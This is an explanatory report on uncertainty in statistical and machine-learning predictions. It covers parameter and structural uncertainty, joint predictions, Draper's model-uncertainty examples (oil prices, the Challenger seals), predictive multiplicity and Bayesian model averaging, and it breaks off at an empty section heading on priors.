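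Bayesian prediction now averages over both the mean and the variance. The usual prior is flat in the mean and in the logarithm of the variance. Averaging normal distributions of different widths gives a *Student t distribution*, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The next outcome is

$$\bar y + s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}\; t_{n-1},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a standard Student t variable with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. For four journeys, the factor $s\sqrt{1 + 1/4}$ is 2.24. The central 95 percent of a t distribution with three degrees of freedom lies within ±3.18, so the interval is 30 ± 7.1 minutes. The plug-in interval is still 30 ± 3.9.

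| Number of journeys | Plug-in, with $s = 2$ | Bayesian, noise standard deviation known to be 2 | Bayesian, noise unknown and $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±3.9 | ±4.8 | ±31.1 |
| 4 | ±3.9 | ±4.4 | ±7.1 |
| 10 | ±3.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.7 |
| 30 | ±3.9 | ±4.0 | ±4.2 |
| 100 | ±3.9 | ±3.9 | ±4.0 |

With four journeys, most of the extra width comes from the unknown variance rather than the unknown mean. Over many repetitions, the Student t interval would contain the next journey 95 percent of the time, and the plug-in interval about 82 percent of the time.

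The sample variance of the four journeys is 4, but the posterior mean of the noise variance is 12 because the posterior has a long upper tail. The variance of the predicted mean is 12/4 = 3, so by the law of total variance, the predictive variance is 12 + 3 = 15. Much of the 12 comes from not knowing how noisy the journeys are, which is parameter uncertainty. The expected noise variance therefore does not always measure data noise alone.

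### A straight line beyond its data

In regression, the effect of parameter uncertainty depends on the input. Suppose the model is $y = a + bx + e$, where the noise $e$ has variance 1, the prior is flat in $a$ and $b$, and the data contain one outcome at each of $x = -2, -1, 0, 1$ and $2$.

The estimate of the intercept $a$ is the average of the five outcomes, and its posterior variance is 1/5. The posterior variance of the slope $b$ is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so it is 1/10. The two are independent in the posterior because the inputs are symmetric around zero. The predictive variance at $x$ is therefore

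$$1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{x^2}{10}.$$

The predictive variance is 1.2 at $x = 0$, 1.6 at the edge of the data, and 4.8 at $x = 6$. An error in the slope has no effect at the centre of the data, $x = 0$. At $x = 6$ it shifts the prediction by six times its size, so it adds 36 times the slope's variance to the predictive variance. The 95 percent Bayesian interval there is ±4.3, while the plug-in interval is ±2.0 and would contain only about 63 percent of outcomes.

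More data would reduce the predictive variance, and so would placing the same number of examples better. Moving the outcomes at −1 and 1 out to −2 and 2 raises the sum of squared inputs to 16 and cuts the predictive variance at $x = 6$ from 4.8 to 3.45.

Whether parameter uncertainty grows with distance from the data depends on the model. The table shows the predictive variance for four models with the same five inputs, the same noise variance and flat priors.

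| Assumed form of the mean | At $x = 0$ | At $x = 2$ | At $x = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| $a + b\sin x$ | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.23 |
| $a + bx$ | 1.20 | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| $a + bx + cx^2$ | 1.49 | 1.89 | 87.4 |

The constant model's prediction is as certain at $x = 6$ as anywhere else, because it does not depend on the input. The sine model's variance rises and falls but never exceeds 1.53. In the quadratic model, a small error in $c$ causes a very large error in the prediction at $x = 6$.

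None of these variances depends on the five outcomes. With known noise and a flat prior, the width of a linear model's prediction depends only on the inputs and the assumed form. The variance of 4.8 leaves out structural uncertainty, so it stays the same even if the straight line is badly wrong at $x = 6$.

### How shared parameters connect future outcomes

Parameter uncertainty also makes future outcomes depend on each other, as it did for the forecaster who did not know the coin's bias. A long journey tomorrow would be evidence that $\theta$ is larger than 30, and therefore a reason to expect a long journey the day after.

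The covariance of two future outcomes measures this dependence. Their noise is independent and contributes nothing, so only the predicted means matter:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1, y_2 \mid D, M) = \mathrm{Cov}[\mu_1(\theta), \mu_2(\theta)].$$

Both journeys have the same mean $\theta$, so their covariance is the posterior variance of $\theta$, which is 1 after four observed journeys. Each journey has a predictive variance of 5, so their correlation is 1/5.

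This correlation seems small, but it dominates any forecast of a long-run average. The average of $k$ future journeys equals $\theta$ plus the average of $k$ independent noise terms, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For the average time over 100 future journeys, the variance is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04. As with repeated coin flips, only the noise averages out. A commuter who treated the journeys as independent, each with variance 5, would calculate a variance of 0.05. They would then give the total time over 100 journeys a standard deviation of 22 minutes instead of 102.

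In regression, the dependence can be negative. In the straight-line example, the covariance of outcomes at $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $1/5 + x_1x_2/10$, which is −3.4 for $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = -6$, giving a correlation of about −0.7. If the true slope is greater than the estimate, the outcome at 6 will tend to be higher than predicted and the one at −6 lower. These errors partly cancel in the average of the two outcomes, which has a variance of 0.7, but add up in their difference, which has a variance of 16.4.

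*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction for one outcome gives only the total variance, which is 5 in the bus example. The forecaster can instead simulate a long series of outcomes, adding each one to the data before drawing the next. The average of the simulated outcomes settles at a value that differs from one series to another. Over many series, these values have a variance of 1, which is the parameter uncertainty.

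The method requires each forecast to equal the average of the possible forecasts after the next outcome is observed. Mittal and colleagues show that several transformer designs intended to ensure this do not guarantee it.

They also calculate how much log probability a forecaster can expect to lose by multiplying separate predictions instead of making a joint one, assuming that the model is right. For the bus example, their formula gives an expected loss of 0.02 nats for two future journeys, 0.49 for ten and 9.5 for a hundred. A loss of 9.5 nats means that the joint prediction typically gives the hundred journeys that actually happen a probability about 14,000 times higher than the product of the separate predictions does.

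### The case for judging joint predictions

Because of this dependence, models can make the same single predictions but different joint ones, as in the coin examples. Wen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate models on both. They propose scoring the probability that a model assigns to several outcomes together, usually by taking its negative logarithm.

Their main theoretical result concerns decisions whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a given number of outcomes. Let $d$ be the expected KL divergence between the exact joint prediction for those outcomes and the model's approximation. Choosing the action that looks best under the approximation loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 0.2. If the reward depends on only one outcome, an accurate prediction of that outcome is enough, so the argument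 for joint predictions applies to decisions that involve several outcomes or several steps.

Joint predictions can matter even when a forecaster is judged only on single predictions. Wen and colleagues prove this for a forecaster who learns from a stream of data without storing it all. Suppose the commuter remembers only that the next journey has a mean of 30 minutes and a variance of 5, and the journey then takes 35 minutes. If noise contributes 4 of the variance and uncertainty about the mean contributes 1, the next forecast should be 31 minutes. If noise contributes 1 and uncertainty about the mean contributes 4, the next forecast should be 34 minutes. Without the joint prediction, the commuter cannot tell how far to adjust the forecast after the new journey.

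Wen and colleagues also bound the *regret* from repeated choices between $K$ actions, which is the total shortfall in reward compared with always taking the best action. Their bound applies to a version of Thompson sampling, a method that draws one plausible environment and takes the action that would be best in it. One term of the bound is $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ per choice, where $\tau$ is the number of future rounds that the joint prediction covers. With ten actions, this term falls to 0.1 only when $\tau$ reaches 5,000. The theorem shows that accurate joint predictions are sufficient, but it gives little guidance on how many outcomes a practical test should include.

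Experiments give more direct evidence. Osband and colleagues generated random two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs and trained several kinds of network on 1 to 1,000 examples. They then measured the KL divergence of the networks' predictions from the true probabilities, both for single outcomes and for ten outcomes jointly.

| Method | Loss on one outcome | Loss on ten outcomes together |
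|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from an approximate posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods have almost the same loss on single outcomes. A single network predicts several outcomes jointly by multiplying its probabilities for each one, so its loss on ten outcomes is roughly ten times its loss on one. The ordinary ensemble barely improves on this. Adding *prior functions*, which are fixed random networks that make the ensemble's members disagree where they have little data, reduces the joint loss by a quarter.

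Osband and colleagues then used the networks to choose among 1,000 actions with 50-dimensional inputs. They left out the posterior-sampling method because it needed too much computation. Over 50,000 choices, networks with a lower joint loss had clearly lower regret, but the correlation between single-outcome loss and regret was not significant. The data were artificial and came from networks similar to those being tested, but the results for joint loss and regret held when the researchers changed the size and type of the generating network.

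Mittal and colleagues found a similar advantage with transformers trained on artificial data. Over 100 rounds of choosing between two actions, simulating long futures reduced regret by up to 60 percent compared with using only the prediction for the next reward. When the transformers were used to choose which examples to label, simulating long futures required nearly ten times fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. Choosing based on predictions for single outcomes wasted labels on examples that were merely noisy.

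Wang, Sun and Grosse argued in 2021 that scores for single predictions almost entirely determine joint scores in practice, so joint scores add little information. Wen and colleagues reply that models with good single-outcome scores can still lack the information needed to explore well. The choice of test inputs may explain part of the disagreement. Ten random inputs from a high-dimensional space usually have little in common, so their outcomes are nearly independent even under the exact posterior. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore proposes *dyadic sampling*, which draws all of a test's inputs from one random pair.

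*Epistemic Neural Networks* applied dyadic sampling to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a small network designed to represent uncertainty hardly changed a classifier's loss on single labels, but lowered its joint loss below that of an ensemble of 100 classifiers. The difference between single and joint scores therefore also appears outside small artificial problems.

A model can make good joint predictions without being trained on them. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that Osband and colleagues use joint prediction mainly for evaluation and train on one example at a time. The paper interprets the joint score as a measure of how quickly a model could learn from new data. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies networks of this kind to choosing batches of molecules to test. Choosing molecules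 by separate predictions might fill a batch with near-copies of one promising molecule, and the whole batch would probably fail if the model were wrong about that molecule.

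## How choosing one model makes a prediction depend on that choice

The predictive integral averages over the parameters of one model form and treats the form as fixed. An analyst chooses that form, often after trying several on the same data, but the usual prediction leaves out uncertainty about that choice. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) examines how this omission affects forecasts.

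### A structure and its parameters

Draper splits a model into parameters $\theta$ and a *structure* $S$, which corresponds to the model form $M$ in the earlier formulas. Statisticians routinely allow for uncertainty about $\theta$, but they often search the data for a single best structure, $S^*$, and then calculate as if they had already known it was right.

Suppose a town used 100, 110 and 121 million litres of water in three successive years, and each figure scatters around a smooth trend with a standard deviation of 1. Growth of 10 percent a year fits these figures exactly. A straight line misses them by 0.33 at most, and the best exponential curve gives the data a probability only 1.09 times as high as the best line does. The two structures nevertheless make very different predictions for ten years after the last record:

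| Structure | Best forecast | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 226 | 210 to 241 |
| Exponential growth | 314 | about 270 to 360 |

Both intervals allow for noise and for uncertainty about the parameters, yet they do not overlap. A forecaster who picks the exponential model because it fits slightly better will report 270 to 360, a range that does not reflect that the other model fit almost as well.

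The forecaster reports $p(y \mid x, D, S^*)$, the predictive integral with $S^*$ in place of $M$. This distribution accounts for noise and parameter uncertainty but not for uncertainty about the choice of $S^*$.

Draper shows that this amounts to using an extreme prior. A forecaster who is unsure of the structure gives each candidate a prior probability $p(S)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(S \mid D) \propto p(S)\, p(D \mid S),$$

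and the full prediction weights each structure's own prediction by $p(S \mid D)$. If $p(S^*) = 1$ and every other structure has a prior probability of zero, the others still have zero after the multiplication, whatever the data are. Only one term of the weighted average remains, and it is $p(y \mid x, D, S^*)$. In the water example, thirty more years of growth along a straight line would leave the exponential's probability at 1.

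Spreading a prior over every possible structure does not work either. Draper considers ten yes-or-no outcomes. They can form 1,024 sequences, so a completely general model has 1,023 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from ten observations. Assuming that the outcomes are independent and share one probability reduces these to a single parameter. Every forecaster therefore has to rule out most structures in advance and decide how many to keep.

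### What a modern system takes as given

A machine-learning system depends on many such choices, and some of them come from default settings that nobody reviewed.

| Choice | How an alternative could change the prediction |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A missing input turns predictable variation into noise |
| Architecture | A quadratic in place of a straight line can make predictions far from the data much less certain |
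| Noise distribution | Heavier tails make extreme outcomes more probable |
| Prior, or penalty on complicated functions | A stronger penalty makes a network treat more of the variation as noise |
| Training data | Records from another hospital or another decade may show a different relationship |
| Preprocessing | Different rules for outliers, missing values or image cropping give the model different data |

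*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites evaluations in which preprocessing strongly affected how many models performed almost equally well and how differently those models behaved.

A wrong choice in any row may not make the prediction look less certain. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that leaving something out of a model does not widen its error bars, because they are calculated only from what the model includes. Varying the model's inputs to see how much the answer changes does not help, since this also tests only what the analyst included.

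### What searching the data does to the result

When forecasters choose a model's structure using the same data they fit it to, the chosen structure fits well partly by luck. For a structure fixed in advance, the *p-value* is the probability of a fit at least as good as the one observed if the outcome were unrelated to the inputs. When there is no real relationship, this p-value averages 0.5. But if an analyst tests 20 independent, irrelevant inputs one at a time and keeps the best, its p-value averages 1/21, or about 0.05.

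Draper reports a much larger test of this effect, a 1991 simulation in which Adams applied 114 regression strategies to artificial data whose outcome was unrelated to every input. The datasets had 10 to 70 examples and 5 to 30 inputs. The strategies combined up to four common steps: removing outliers, selecting inputs, transforming the inputs and transforming the outcome. Some selected inputs stepwise, adding or removing one at a time, and others used Mallows's $C_p$, a score that balances fit against the number of inputs. Every strategy that selected inputs either way had an average p-value below 0.01. The worst strategies averaged well below 0.001, and Draper found some of them uncomfortably close to textbook advice.

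The same luck makes prediction intervals too narrow. In a regression, the estimated noise variance is roughly $(1 - R^2)$ times the variance of the outcome, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the inputs appear to explain. Suppose a search finds inputs that appear to explain half the variance of a normally distributed outcome but actually explain none. The predicted standard deviation is then 71 percent of the true one, and a 95 percent interval centred on the true mean would contain only 83 percent of new outcomes. The irrelevant inputs also shift the centre of the interval at random, which lowers the coverage to about 74 percent.

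In a comment published with Draper's paper, the statistician Benedikt Pötscher objected that the mistake lies in using formulas that assume nobody searched for a structure, rather than in choosing the structure. He added that an analyst can in principle correct for the search. Draper agreed, but replied that nobody had yet described a realistic data analysis, with all its informal decisions, precisely enough to work out the correction.

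Machine-learning researchers usually deal with the problem by measuring the chosen model's errors on data not used in the search. This removes the luck, as long as they don't then use the same data to choose between models, but it does not settle which structure is right. If the forecaster in the water example holds back the third year, the line through the first two years predicts 120 and the exponential predicts 121. The recorded value was 121, with a standard deviation of 1, so the test barely separates the two structures, even though their forecasts ten years on differ by 88.

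### Ten models of the price of oil

In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices up to 2020. They ran each of ten leading economic models under twelve scenarios, or sets of assumptions about matters such as economic growth and oil production. Their summary focused on one "reference" scenario, a plausible middle case, although they warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast.

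Under the reference scenario, the ten models implied a price of about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90 percent range of about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

Draper separates three kinds of uncertainty in this exercise, following a division from *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987). *Scenario uncertainty* is uncertainty about the assumptions that go into the models. *Model uncertainty*, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report, is uncertainty about which of the ten models correctly turns those assumptions into prices. *Predictive uncertainty* is what would remain if both the scenario and the model were known. The range of $27 to $51 reflects only disagreement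 between the models.

Draper's reanalysis added the other two. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. He weighted the ten models equally. The forum had not estimated predictive uncertainty, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25 percent of each forecast.

| | Reference scenario, disagreement between models only | All scenarios, with predictive uncertainty |
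|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | $39 | $46 |
| 90 percent range | $27 to $51 | $20 to $92 |
| Probability of $13 or less | about 1 in 5,000, assuming a normal distribution | slightly under 1 in 100 |

The variance of the new forecast is 895, of which scenarios contribute 354, models 363 and predictive uncertainty 178. The last number depends heavily on Draper's assumption of a 25 percent standard deviation. With 5 percent instead, predictive uncertainty would contribute only about 1 percent of the total variance.

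Draper argues that decision-makers who had seen the wider distribution would have hedged more, and that all the information for it was available in 1980. The reanalysis makes the actual price of $13 far less surprising, but that price is still below the distribution's 1 percent point. The range also widens mostly in the wrong direction. The upper limit rises by $41 and the lower limit falls by only $7, mainly because two scenarios assumed a sudden drop in production by the oil-exporting countries. Adding structures helps only to the extent that the list includes something like what happens, and even the most optimistic scenario had an average forecast of $29. Someone worried about a price collapse would therefore have learned less from the exercise than someone worried about a shortage.

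### Equal test scores and different predictions

Machine-learning engineers commonly choose $S^*$ by its score on held-out data, but many models may have nearly the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in 2020 with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In examples from image recognition, language processing and medicine, such models behaved very differently when conditions changed.

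*Predictive multiplicity* is the related problem that equally accurate models give different answers for the same case. Accuracy alone only loosely limits how much they disagree. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 20 percent. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound for numerical predictions. If two models each have an average squared error of 1 over 100 predictions, they can differ by as much as 20 on a single prediction. This happens when one model is 10 too high on that prediction, the other is 10 too low, and both are exactly right on the rest.

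Equally accurate time-series models can also disagree about whether a value will rise or fall. Suppose the true value is 10 on both of the next two days. One model predicts 9 and then 11, and another predicts 11 and then 9. Their errors are the same size on each day, but one forecasts a rise and the other a fall. Albini and colleagues compared 19 neural forecasting architectures on 11 datasets and found that models that performed almost equally well often predicted changes in opposite directions. The amount of disagreement about the path as a whole was largely unrelated to the amount at individual time steps.

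Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied how often models disagree about individual patients. They trained 50 networks for each combination of four architectures and five kinds of medical image. The networks in each group differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. At least two of the 50 networks disagreed on as few as 1.2 percent of cases for blood-cell images and as many as 50 percent for breast ultrasound.

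How many of these networks appear equally good depends on how they are compared. Lockfisch and colleagues could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group when they compared overall accuracies. But the breast-ultrasound test set has just 156 images, and accuracies within one group there varied by up to 16 percentage points, so this comparison could easily miss real differences. A more sensitive test compares two networks image by image. By that test, only 12 percent of the other networks with one architecture were indistinguishable from the best on abdominal scans. However, picking the best of 50 networks after seeing the results exaggerates that network's lead. When the same test used the network that the researchers had tuned first as the reference, 67 percent were indistinguishable from it.

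In Draper's terms, the 50 networks in a group share one structure and differ in $\theta$, so their disagreement is parameter uncertainty, which Draper's $p(y \mid x, D, S^*)$ would include. A single trained network makes a plug-in prediction, which includes neither parameter nor structural uncertainty. The disagreement between Albini and colleagues' 19 architectures includes both kinds of uncertainty.

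Agreement between models does not show that a prediction is right, either. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that all 50 networks classified wrongly, so comparing the networks could not reveal these errors.

Evidence about changed conditions is more mixed. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large pretrained models for tabular data on populations unlike those they had learned from. Every model did worse there, and one, LimiX, declined more than its ordinary test score would suggest. Because the models' ordinary test scores differed, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of identical models trained from different random starts. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that variation between such training runs also increases the evidence needed to call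 one medical-imaging method better than another. A researcher who ignores this variation may choose $S^*$ because of a lucky random start.

Models with similar accuracy do not always disagree much. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia to predict who would return to prison for a new offence. They found many models with similar accuracy and derived the lowest average agreement such a set could have. The actual agreement was substantially higher. All of these models were short scoring rules built from the same 43 features, with the direction of each feature's effect fixed in advance. The result therefore covers only rules of this form, and another kind of model might still give different predictions.

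### When one model is enough

The most obvious reason to use one model is to save computation, since averaging ten networks takes about ten times as much for each prediction. The extra computation is easy to justify for a cancer diagnosis but not for a film recommendation, where a wrong answer does little harm.

Another reason to deploy a single model is that people may need to understand and challenge its prediction. Singh and Castillo point out that combining models makes a risk assessment harder to interpret, which matters when it can affect someone's parole. As a compromise, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, correct equally accurate models where those models disagree, then train one interpretable model to imitate the result. Deploying one model for interpretability doesn't justify hiding the others. A prison could use a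 single readable score and still report how much it would change under other models.

One model also suffices when the alternatives give nearly the same predictions. In the discussion of Draper's paper, David Spiegelhalter proposed measuring this by the KL divergence between the averaged result and the result from one model. He tried it on Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights, using six noise distributions with tails of different weight. The most probable distribution (posterior probability 0.29) gave a divergence of 0.016 nats. A less probable one (0.18) gave only 0.005 nats, so it was the better single choice. The forecaster must compute the average first, so the method saves effort only if they will use the chosen model many times.

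Alternative models are most likely to agree where data are plentiful. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their random seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smallest models' predictions never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. A single large model may therefore represent the alternatives well on ordinary text but less well on unusual text.

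The strongest argument for using one model is that it can be flexible enough to include the alternatives. Draper notes that treating an estimated noise variance as known is a small example of relying on $S^*$. The Student t distribution removes this problem. Similarly, a larger model can turn uncertainty about structure into uncertainty about parameters, which the predictive integral already accounts for.

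Using all the available predictors, without selecting among them, works well when there are enough data for the extra parameters. A comment printed with *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) describes a regression that predicts body fat from all 13 available measurements. With 251 people in the dataset, its 90 percent intervals contained 86 percent of held-out cases. This was better than any of the standard selection methods, though no better than averaging over models. On artificial data with the same statistical pattern and ten times as many cases, the intervals contained 89 percent.

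With few data, a flexible model can give a forecast too uncertain to be useful. In the water example, a quadratic curve includes the straight line as a special case and can bend much as the exponential does. With a flat prior, its forecast is 286 plus or minus 289. That range covers both the linear and exponential forecasts but is too wide to plan with. Narrowing it would require a prior that favours gentle curves, which is another assumption.

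The defence also requires averaging over the flexible model's parameters. Large neural networks can represent a huge range of functions, so a single architecture may well include the rival models, but most networks predict using only one fitted set of parameters. The medical-image networks disagreed about the same patients even though they shared the same flexible architecture and training data.

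## Averaging predictions over several models

A forecaster who cannot tell which of several models is right can keep them all and average their predictions. *Bayesian model averaging* does this by weighting each model's prediction by the model's posterior probability. It extends the predictive integral, which averages over the parameters of one model, to average over models as well.

### From a prior over models to a weighted prediction

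Suppose there are $K$ candidate models, $M_1$ to $M_K$. The forecaster gives each model a prior probability $p(M_k)$, and these probabilities add up to one. Each model also needs a prior on its own parameters.

The forecaster then works out what probability each model gave to the data. A model with free parameters gives a different answer for each setting, so the forecaster averages the likelihood over the prior:

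$$p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M_k)\, p(\theta \mid M_k)\, d\theta.$$

This average is the *marginal likelihood*. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior over models to give the posterior weights,

$$w_k = p(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(D \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)},$$

and the final prediction is the weighted mixture

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_k w_k\, p(y \mid x, D, M_k).$$

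Each term in the sum is itself a predictive integral. As Steel (2019) explains in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, the prediction therefore averages first over parameter values within each model and then over the models.

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. In one model, the coin is fair. In the other, its probability of heads has a uniform prior. Each model has a prior probability of 1/2. Under the fair-coin model, the observed sequence of flips has a probability of 1/1024. Under the uniform prior, getting eight heads has a probability of 1/11, split equally among 45 sequences, so the observed one has a probability of 1/495. The posterior weights are therefore 0.326 for the fair-coin model and 0.674 for the uniform-prior model. The probability that the next flip is heads is 1/2 under the first model and 3/4 under the second, and the weighted average is 0.669.

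The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is called the *Bayes factor*. Here it is 1024/495, or about 2.1 in favour of the unknown bias. The best-fitting bias, 0.8, makes the sequence 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does, but the marginal likelihood averages over all possible biases, including those that fit badly. If the coin had landed heads five times, the best-fitting bias would be 1/2, and the Bayes factor would be 2.7 in favour of the fair coin. The marginal likelihood thus penalises unneeded flexibility without a separate penalty term.

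For most models, nobody can compute the integral exactly. A common approximation to its logarithm is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters minus $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, where $k$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of examples. This is the basis of the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC). For the coin, the approximation divides 6.9 by $\sqrt{10}$, which gives 2.2 instead of the exact 2.1.

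### A variance with three parts

The law of total variance, applied first to the choice of model and then to the parameters within each model, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{E}[\sigma_k^2(\theta)] + \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{Var}[\mu_k(\theta)] + \sum_k w_k (m_k - m)^2.$$

Here $m_k$ is the mean prediction of model $k$, and $m$ is the weighted average of these means. The sums measure, in order, the expected noise, the parameter uncertainty within models, and the disagreement between models.

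Take two models, A and B, with the following predictions for one input:

| | Model A | Model B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Mean prediction | 10 | 16 | 11.8 |
| Noise variance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parameter variance | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Squared distance of the mean from 11.8 | 3.24 | 17.64 | 7.56 |

The total variance is 4 + 1.3 + 7.56 = 12.86. A forecaster who used only model A would report a variance of 5 and, assuming normal distributions, a 95 percent interval from 5.6 to 14.4. If the weights are right, about 26 percent of outcomes will fall outside that interval.

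With two models weighted $w$ and $1-w$, the disagreement term equals $w(1-w)$ times the squared distance between their means. For a given distance, it is largest when the weights are equal. It is zero when the means coincide, even if the forecaster has no idea which model is right.

A mean and a variance can describe a mixture badly. In this example, the averaged distribution has one peak near 10 and a long shoulder on its right. If B's mean were 18 instead of 16, there would be two peaks, with a dip around 15. The average of the two means would then fall between the peaks, at a value that is not especially likely under either model.

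Averaging can also hide a disagreement that readers need to know about. Steel describes a study of capital punishment in which the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, depending on the assumptions. A single average would hide the models' disagreement about whether executions save lives or lead to more deaths. Draper recommends publishing each model structure's prediction and weight alongside the average, so that readers can judge the combination.

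### Six models of the space shuttle's seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the six joints of this type. The night before, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the seals fail, because the forecast for the launch was 31°F (about −1°C). None of the 23 earlier flights had taken off at a temperature below 53°F (12°C).

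Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used the data available that night to estimate the probability of erosion in the main O-rings. Such erosion is one of two conditions that together cause a seal to fail. They used a logistic regression, which converts a score based on temperature into a probability. It gave each joint an average erosion probability of 0.88 at 31°F, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.

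Draper reanalysed the same data with six model structures, giving each the same prior probability. The structures differed in the curve that converts the score to a probability, in how temperature entered the model, and in whether the pressure of an earlier leak test mattered.

| Structure | Posterior weight | Mean erosion probability at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, temperature | 0.286 | 0.90 |
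| Probit curve, temperature | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Complementary log-log curve, temperature | 0.282 | 0.97 |
| Logistic curve, temperature and pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| Logistic curve, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.54 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The first five structures fit the earlier flights almost equally well, and their predictions were nearly identical at the temperatures of those flights, diverging only at 31°F.

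The averaged erosion probability was still 0.88, but its 90 percent interval widened to between 0.33 and 1. The variance has no noise term because the quantity of interest is itself a probability. It is 0.0338 within structures plus 0.0135 between them, or 0.0473 in total, compared with 0.0227 for the simple logistic structure alone.

Structures with small weights account for much of this variance. The one with squared temperature has only 6 percent of the weight but contributes over 40 percent of the total variance, because its prediction is very uncertain and its mean is far from the others. The no-effect structure has half a percent of the weight but contributes about a quarter of the variance between structures. A forecaster who drops improbable models to save time may therefore substantially underestimate the uncertainty.

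The wider interval would not have changed the decision, because the launch was unacceptably risky under either analysis. A single launch also cannot show which interval was better calibrated, since assessing calibration requires many predictions with known outcomes.

### Tests on held-out cases

Hoeting and colleagues tested Bayesian model averaging on two medical datasets. Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) summarise the results in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*.

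The first dataset came from a trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease. The models predicted survival from 14 patient characteristics and the treatment. The most probable model had only 17 percent of the posterior probability, and a model published earlier by other researchers had 5 percent.

Hoeting and colleagues randomly split the patients into two groups with 61 deaths each, fitted the models to one group and scored them on the other. For each death, they took the probability the model had given that the patient who died would be the one to die, out of all patients still at risk. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better.

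| Method | Score on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 217.1 |
| Stepwise selection | 220.7 |
| Most probable single model | 221.6 |

The gap of 3.6 between averaging and stepwise selection is 0.059 per death, so averaging typically gave patients who died a probability about 6 percent higher than stepwise selection did.

Hoeting and colleagues also sorted the held-out patients into risk groups. Among the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81 percent died, compared with 75 percent for stepwise selection and 72 percent for the most probable model. Draper pointed out in a published comment that these percentages have standard errors of 5 or 6 points. In the low- and medium-risk groups together, the death rates were 18 percent for averaging, 19 percent for stepwise selection and 17 percent for the most probable model, which did marginally best. Draper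 expected that repeating the random split many times would probably confirm a small advantage for averaging.

In the second study, the models predicted the body fat of 251 men from 13 measurements. Each measurement can be in or out of the regression, which gives 8,192 models. The best model had 14 percent of the posterior probability, and the best ten together had 57 percent. On held-out cases, averaging and the full regression with all 13 measurements both gave better interval coverage than the standard selection methods. The coverage figure for the full regression has a standard error of 3.3 points, so differences of a few points on this one split could again be luck.

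Larger comparisons give stronger support for averaging. *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty* (Porwal and Raftery, 2022) compared 21 methods on simulated data based on a wide range of real datasets. Three adaptive versions of Bayesian model averaging did best across all the tasks, which included predicting single values and intervals. Because the researchers chose the process that generated the outcomes, the ranking may not hold when every candidate model is badly wrong.

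### How priors affect the weights

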